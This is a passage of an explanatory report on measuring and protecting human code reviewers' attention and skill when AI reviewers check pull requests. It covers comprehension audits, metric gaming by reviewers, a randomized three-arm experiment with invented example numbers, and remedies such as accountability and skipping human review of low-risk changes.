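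Gaze indicates attention more directly than any click log. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Looking longer may not have helped them, because a reviewer who notices something odd will keep looking at it. Where people look may be more informative than how long they look. In another experiment that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who thought a program had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests.

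In *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, Hijazi, Durães and colleagues combined gaze with heart rate and pupil size to predict the quality of a review, with an accuracy of 87.77%. But their system also used the reviewer's expertise, the complexity of the code and the time taken, so the accuracy can't be attributed to the sensors alone. Few developers would agree to wear a heart monitor for every pull request. A team could more reasonably use sensors in a short experiment to test whether measures from its everyday review records track attention at all.

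### Changes in how reviewers write

If reviewers' comments became vaguer as their attention faded, software could detect the fading without sensors. In September 2026, Yu, Liu and Zhang's *Beyond Lexical Metrics* tested this idea with the same 400 reviewers of agents' code as *Habituation at the Gate*. They measured 10,104 comments in four standard ways and compared comments from different stages of each person's reviewing.

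| Measure | What it captures | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How varied the vocabulary is | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Shannon entropy | How unpredictable the words are (bits per word) | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Names from the code, file paths and line numbers, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructive wording | Share of comments with a question, some code or a verb such as "rename" | 73.3% | 70.7% |

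None of the four measures declined significantly, even among longer comments. The comments, with a median of 11 words, may have been too short to show a decline. Comments can also score well on these measures without having anything to do with bugs. For example, "Please rename `tmp` to `orderTotal`" is specific and constructive, but the reviewer may have missed that the total ignores refunds.

The researchers had more success with sentence embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between a reviewer's early and late comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled the comments. So reviewers' comments changed over time, but in a different direction for each person.

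A small neural network then tried to tell from five consecutive comments whether they came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments. It used three statistics calculated from the embeddings. The researchers scored it by F1, which combines the share of late sets that the network identified with the share of its "late" labels that were correct. It scored 0.74, but a program that always answered "late" would score 0.71, because 55% of the sets were late. The difference is easier to see in a typical 100 sets:

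| | Late sets labelled "late" (out of 55) | Early sets labelled "late" (out of 45) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "late" | 55 | 45 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | about 48 | about 28 | 0.74 |

As an alarm for fading attention, the network would go off for most reviewers while they were still in their early period.

Even this modest success may be partly an artefact. Two of the three statistics measure how similar a set is to the reviewer's first five comments. The next few sets share some of those comments, so they would look similar even if the reviewer's writing never changed. Based on the study's numbers, about a third of the early sets would overlap this way, and the network recognised only about 38% of early sets. The researchers don't mention excluding the overlap.

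More importantly, the researchers labelled comments only by their place in the sequence and had no data on bugs, so the network learned to recognise late comments rather than careless ones. A reviewer who moved from web pages to databases would write about different things and seem to drift, however carefully they read. Another might stop reading closely but keep asking "Should this be private?" and show no drift. Yu and colleagues recommend monitoring reviewers by the distance between their early and late comments, though they acknowledge that bug rates after merging would be a cleaner test.

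Wording doesn't seem to give an early warning either. Changes in the approval rate helped predict later changes in technical specificity, but there was little sign of the reverse.

### Asking people to explain a change

Someone who has read a change properly should be able to explain it. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) used this idea in an experiment in which participants reviewed a change and then answered a questionnaire about it.

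A team could do the same with a few randomly chosen pull requests. Soon after the approval, a colleague who knows the change would ask the reviewer two or three questions, such as what happens if the payment service doesn't respond. The reviewer would answer without AI. The questions should cover behaviour that the AI's summary leaves out, since otherwise a reviewer could pass by reading only the summary.

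A reviewer who can't answer could then spend 20 minutes with the code, still without AI. If they can answer after that, they probably had the skill but hadn't read closely. If they still can't, they may lack the skill or not know that part of the system. Being able to explain a change doesn't mean a reviewer would find a bug in it, since they can understand what a function does without realising that it should do something else.

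Bodkin and colleagues propose a much more demanding version, the comprehension audit, for companies that build the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering, possibly spanning many pull requests, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting at short notice, to prevent cramming. The team could use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Each important part would need at least one person present who understood it.

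The auditors would give one of three grades:

| Grade | What it means | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody understands every important part | Work continues |
| Conditional pass | The gaps are in less critical areas, or follow a colleague's departure | The team must fill the gaps by a deadline |
| Failure | Nobody understands something important | The company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem |

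After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The team could appeal, and no individual would face discipline.

If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. But finding one failure is much easier than measuring the failure rate. If two of the 22 audits failed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 28%, so a company would struggle to tell whether understanding was getting worse.

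No company has tried the full scheme. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with two auditors, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. The pilot would measure whether the auditors agree on their ratings, with a target of 90%, but it wouldn't test whether teams that pass let fewer bugs through. If the pilot found few gaps, the company wouldn't know whether its staff understood their work or the auditors had asked poor questions. The audits would also examine the people who directed the work, who may not be the ones who reviewed the code.

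### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose a company worries that its reviewers are commenting too little and requires at least two human comments on every pull request. Before the rule, reviewers wrote 110 comments on 100 pull requests, and 16 of those comments pointed out bugs. Afterwards, they write 200 comments on the same number of pull requests. They split one remark into two, praise a test, query a variable name or paste in something an AI wrote. Still only 16 comments point out bugs, and authors have 90 more comments to answer. If the number pointing out bugs later fell to 10, reviewers could still write 200 comments, so the total would not show the drop.

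Other measures are just as easy to game. Reviewers can avoid long runs of approvals by rejecting every ninth change over something trivial, and an AI can make any comment sound specific. Moritz Beller of Meta calls time one of the least gameable measures in an interview published by Aviator, *The Science Behind DAT, Meta’s Productivity Metric* (2025). But he was discussing developers' productivity, and time on screen is easier to fake than time spent writing code.

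Meta's use of Eyeball Time is a better model. The company's target was to reduce waiting, and it watched Eyeball Time only to make sure reviewers weren't getting faster by skipping the reading. A team could likewise watch viewing time without setting a target for it or using it in appraisals. It could also check occasionally whether reviewers who catch seeded bugs have spent longer on the faulty file than those who miss them. If that difference disappears, viewing time is no longer a useful sign of attention, perhaps because people have learned to leave files open.

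### The measures compared

The table includes the two tests with known bugs for comparison.

| Measure | Evidence about vigilance | Evidence about skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first review | None; mostly measures the queue | None | Almost nothing |
| Viewing time per file | Moderate, when compared with the same person's past reviews | Weak; experts may need less time | Low, if the review tool can log it |
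| Human comments per line | Weak; depends on the code and on what the AI has already raised | Weak | Low, but someone must filter out bots |
| Approval rate | Weak; better code also raises it | None | Almost nothing |
| Runs of silent approvals | Weak and untested; long runs occur by chance | None | Almost nothing |
| Comment wording | None shown; detects changes in topic and style | None shown | Low |
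| Self-rated confidence | Very weak | Very weak | Low |
| Gaze | Moderate; researchers have linked it to bugs found | Some, when combined with other data | High, and intrusive |
| Short comprehension check | Promising but untested | Promising, if the reviewer gets a second chance with the code | Under an hour per check |
| Full comprehension audit | Indirect; tests a team's understanding and not each review | Promising but untested | About 45 auditor hours per audit |
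| Seeded-bug audit | Strong for a large team | Weak, because a miss can have either cause | High; needs many realistic bugs |
| Unassisted test on old changes | Weak, because people try harder in a test | Strong | Moderate; takes reviewers away from their work |

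## How could a team show that AI review is the cause, and test a remedy?

Suppose a team's reviewers caught 55% of known bugs last year and 40% this year, after the team adopted AI review. The AI reviewer may have caused the drop, but so may other changes that probably happened in the same year, such as coding agents writing more of the code, the review queue growing and some experienced reviewers leaving. More careful records won't separate the effects of these changes, because they happened at the same time. The team has to vary only the AI reviewer, by randomly assigning how people review each pull request.

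### Three ways to review a pull request

A program assigns each new pull request at random to one of three arms before anyone opens it:

| Arm | What the reviewer knows | When the AI's comments appear |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI reviewer will check the change before it merges | Not during the review |
| AI after | An AI reviewer will also check the change | Once the reviewer has submitted a complete review |
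| AI first | An AI reviewer has already checked the change | Before the reviewer starts |

In the "AI after" arm, only what the reviewer submits before seeing the comments counts as the reviewer's own work.

Reviewers in "No AI" and "AI after" search the same kind of code with nothing to guide them, but those in "AI after" expect the AI to catch what they miss. If they find fewer bugs, that expectation has made them less careful. Reviewers in "AI first" also have the AI as a backup, but they read its comments while they search. If they find even fewer of the bugs that the AI missed than reviewers in "AI after" do, the likely cause is anchoring. Checking comments also takes time, so the team should record how long people spend on files where the AI left none.

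Tufano and colleagues had no condition equivalent to "AI after". Their developers either worked alone or started from a finished review, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expecting help from the effect of seeing it.

Large companies already run trials of this kind. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes how Meta used ID numbers to assign 15,794 risky changes to one of two review processes. In the Meta trials described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, engineers couldn't tell which version of a tool they had. But reviewers in the three-arm experiment have to know which arm they are in, so some in the "No AI" arm may try harder because they feel watched.

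Keeping AI out of the "No AI" arm is also difficult. Of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked about their own use of AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading. The team should ask pull request authors not to run the AI reviewer beforehand, and reviewers to leave their own assistants off until they submit. Some will forget, but their pull requests should stay in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Interviewees turned to AI most for large changes and unfamiliar code, so excluding the reviews where someone used AI would leave the "No AI" arm with the easier ones.

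### A test set without planted bugs

The AI reviewer runs on every pull request, using the version that the human first saw. In "No AI" it runs after the merge but before release, so that what the team told the reviewer is true. (Reviewers who know about this late check may still relax a little, which would make the measured effect too small.)

In "No AI" and "AI after", the human therefore submits a review without having seen what the AI found. Two engineers who don't know which arm the review was in decide which of the AI's findings are real bugs worth fixing, and check how many of those the human reported independently. This tests reviewers on real bugs in the team's own code, so the team doesn't have to plant bugs and keep them out of the product.

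This test uses only bugs that the AI can find, so it doesn't directly measure how well reviewers catch the bugs the AI misses, which the team depends on people to find. The two kinds may differ a lot in difficulty. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught about 55% of the bugs that the best AI reviewer caught, but only 36% of those it missed. Reviewers would also do worse on this test if they sensibly left bugs such as missing input checks to the AI and searched harder for race conditions.

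These findings also can't measure anchoring, because reviewers in the "AI first" arm have already read them. Instead, the team counts the real bugs that only the human found. Random assignment gives each arm about the same number of bugs that the AI missed. If people find eight of them in one arm and four in another, the residual detection rate in the second arm is roughly half that in the first, however many such bugs there were. These finds are rare, so a team that can run a seeded-bug audit should use seeded bugs here as well.

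### When one arm affects another

Because the same people review in all three arms, habits may carry over from one arm to the next. If AI has made reviewers less vigilant even when it is off, as it may have done to the Polish doctors, they will do equally badly in every arm, and the experiment will find no effect. The team can reduce this problem by assigning each reviewer to one arm for several weeks at a time and ignoring the first few days of each period. Permanently assigning each person to one arm would reduce it further, but with only a few dozen reviewers, those in one arm could easily be better than those in another.

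Developers also carry knowledge from one pull request to the next. An AI comment about a missing check may remind someone to look for the same mistake in the next pull request, as the human comments did in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues. The team should therefore assign all pull requests from one piece of work to the same arm of the experiment.

The arms also draw on the same reviewers' time. If reviews in "No AI" take longer, other work waits longer and people may rush it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem at Meta, where automatic approval of some changes may have altered the queue for the rest. A team can check for this by looking at work outside the experiment. When Meta tried naming an individual reviewer on changes that had gone only to a group, a developer objected that this would take time from other changes. The researchers looked at changes that already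 had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in how long those changes spent in review.

### Staggering the start across teams

Randomly assigning pull requests to get AI review or not can measure immediate effects. Habituation and skill decay take months, so a company has to compare whole teams over a longer period. It can do this with a staggered rollout, in which teams get the AI reviewer in random order. With twelve teams, three might start in each of January, April, July and October. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison group, and every team takes the same unassisted tests or audits throughout. A company that already uses AI review everywhere can instead switch it off for a few months, one group of teams at a time.

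Teams have to start using AI review in a random order because those that choose their own date may choose it for a reason, as the maintainers who adopted GitHub's AI reviewer may have done in the study by Xu and colleagues. A team also can't just compare its own record before and after adoption, because the pull requests may change too. In that study, people submitted many more pull requests in the first month after adoption, and later they submitted fewer than in the comparison group. Their pull requests also changed about a third fewer files. These differences might raise or lower the number of bugs reviewers catch per pull request even if they read the code as they did before.

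The gaps between starting dates need to be long. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company that doubled its output, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months. That estimate is for writing code, but reviewing habits could change just as slowly.

### An example with 40 developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Forty developers each review five pull requests a week. For four weeks, the team changes nothing and has two engineers check each bug that the AI reviewer reports. The AI reports 240 bugs in 800 pull requests, and the engineers find that 80 are real and worth fixing. The team can expect about 80 usable findings in the next 800 pull requests.

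The planned experiment runs for twelve weeks, with 800 pull requests in each arm. If each engineer takes ten minutes to check a reported bug, the experiment will use 240 hours of engineers' time.

Before starting, the team writes down its rules, so that nobody can choose a convenient standard afterwards. Meta does the same in its trials, which have "goal" measures that should improve and "guardrail" measures that must not get worse. The team's rules are:

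- It will test a remedy if reviewers report at least ten percentage points fewer of the withheld findings in "AI after" than in "No AI", and the 95% interval excludes zero.
- It will make "AI after" its normal process only if people there find significantly more of the bugs that the AI missed than in "AI first", and pull requests take at most 10% longer to merge.
- It will end the "No AI" arm immediately if a bug from it causes a serious incident.

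After twelve weeks, it has these results:

| | No AI | AI after | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs that the AI found | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Of those, reported by the human without seeing the AI's comments | 44 (55%) | 28 (35%) | Not measurable |
| Real bugs that only the human found | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Total caught before merge | 56 | 88 | 84 |

Reviewers who expected a backstop reported 20 percentage points fewer of the withheld findings, with an interval from about 5 to 35 points. That meets the rule for testing a remedy. The bottom row still supports keeping AI review, because both arms with AI caught many more bugs than people did alone.

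The result on anchoring is inconclusive. Of the bugs the AI had missed, people found half as many in "AI first" as in "AI after", but with only twelve such bugs, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about two times in five. The team therefore keeps showing the AI's comments first, though it hasn't established that this is harmless.

The team could also have missed a smaller effect of expecting help. If the true fall had been from 55% to 45%, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. To have a good chance, the team would need about 390 findings in each arm, which would take more than a year of reviews. Detecting a halving in the bugs that only people find would take almost a year and a half, and the AI reviewer would have changed several times by then.

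The team could create about 40 more withheld findings by hiding a random half of the AI's comments in "AI first" until the reviewer submits. That would be enough to detect a fall from 35% to about 14%. But reviewers would have to know that some comments were missing, and might search harder as a result.

The team chooses accountability as its remedy. For another twelve weeks, 20 randomly chosen developers have to explain a sample of their reviews to a colleague, and the other 20 don't. All pull requests use the "AI after" process so the team can keep withholding findings. Even if accountability fully restored detection, from 35% to 55%, the team would have only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the improvement, because results from the same person tend to be alike.

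### Holding reviewers accountable

Flight-simulator research gives some support for accountability as a remedy. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a university thesis, Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

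Accountability did not work as well on professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their use of the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, though they may just have been more conscientious. In an earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also stress whether people saw themselves as accountable. A software team may therefore gain little from a new accountability rule if its developers don't take the responsibility seriously.

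No one seems to have tested whether accountability helps code reviewers catch what an AI reviewer misses. The closest evidence comes from Meta's trials, where naming an individual reviewer instead of a whole group cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, but reviewers looked at each change for about as long as before. The change in assignment made people respond sooner, but there is no sign that they read more carefully.

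Meta added a named reviewer to its riskiest code changes, along with a warning that authors could bypass only by giving a reason. Paraspatki and colleagues report 6% more comments and 1% more viewing time, while changes took only 0.45% longer to process. About 10% more of the changes ended below the high-risk threshold. But a model calculates that risk, and authors could avoid the warning by lowering the score. The trial did not count bugs caught, and it could not separate the effect of the extra reviewer from that of the warning.

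### Making people judge first

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human has finished (the "AI after" arm), but they did not test this. Someone could estimate the result from their data by combining each unaided review with GPT-4's review of the same program and counting the planted issues that at least one of them found. The estimate would be too high if reviewers relax when they know that AI comments are coming. This remedy addresses anchoring, but reviewers would still expect the AI to catch what they miss, so it would not have solved the main problem in the 40-developer example.

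The process would save no reviewing time, since people would do a full review and then read the comments. Developers would also lose help that many of them like. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower.

In a lighter version, reviewers make a judgment without having to do a full review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes prompts that make reviewers give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or name the failure they expect before seeing a test result. The main evidence is an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which 199 people made decisions about food with help from an AI. Such prompts reduced overreliance on the AI, but people disliked them.

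*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past a prompt. If deadlines stay the same, answering prompts may also leave reviewers less time to think about the most serious changes. People can ignore a mild prompt, which may be why the word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's simulator.

### Rotation and practice

Yu and colleagues suggest three ways to counter habituation, but tested none of them. They would limit how many of an agent's pull requests any one person reviews, add a second look at long runs of approvals, and give reviewers a dashboard that shows their own approval rate next to later defects.

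Rotation could backfire if it sends code to people who don't know it, because a new reviewer may be more alert but know too little to find the bug. When Meta's recommendation tool favoured less busy reviewers, authors often passed over an unsuitable first suggestion and picked someone further down the list. In a later trial, a tool that chose people with more relevant experience for risky changes increased total viewing time by about 11%. Rotating only among people who know the relevant part of the system would be safer, though a small team may have just one or two of them.

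Regular practice without AI is the only one of these remedies aimed mainly at skill. Pilots who had recently flown by hand did better in tests, but they had not been randomly assigned to practise. No one has shown that practice without AI preserves reviewing skill. At the pace in the example, a developer who did one review in 20 without AI would do about one a month, which may be too few. Practising on old pull requests with known bugs avoids any risk to the product and gives immediate feedback, but it takes time away from real reviews.

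| Remedy | Tested on code review? | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Partly; Meta measured comments and time, not bugs caught | Small |
| Human review first | No | A full unaided review, plus time to read the AI's comments |
| Prompts for an initial judgment | No | Probably a few minutes per review |
| Reviewer rotation | No | Slower reviews of unfamiliar code |
| Practice without AI | No | The practice time itself |

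### Dropping human review of low-risk changes

A team could also stop asking people to review changes that rarely contain bugs. This would shorten the queue and make bugs more common in what remains, which might help reviewers stay alert. It would also save time, whereas most of the other remedies would take more. At Meta, changes that went through the automatic system spent 35% less time in review, including waiting, than changes that people reviewed.

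The safety record so far is good. Adams and colleagues report that these changes were reverted a third as often as others at Meta and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta had selected them for being safe, so they would probably have done better than average with human review too. In a smaller case, the web-hosting company Vercel reports in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that it reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped human review. The true revert rate is therefore probably below 0.6%, though some bugs never lead to a revert.

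A team can get stronger evidence by continuing to send a random tenth of its low-risk changes to a person. If careful reviewers find nothing worth fixing in 300 of them, probably fewer than about 1% of the other low-risk changes contain a bug that such reviewers would catch. The team can start with a strict definition of low risk and widen it as results come in. Meta at first automatically approved only changes in the quarter with the lowest predicted risk, and later began considering those in the lowest half. Meta's coding agent RACER follows preset instructions for each kind of task, and its changes can skip human review only if those instructions have gone 60 days without causing an incident. Once approved, these changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

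Nobody has measured whether people read the remaining changes more carefully once they stop reviewing low-risk ones. To find out, a team could randomly choose which groups stop reviewing low-risk changes first, then compare how many seeded bugs each group catches in riskier changes. It should also watch its junior developers, who may have learned the system by reviewing simple changes. Adams and colleagues judge that Meta has lost little shared knowledge so far, but expect this could change as more code skips human review.
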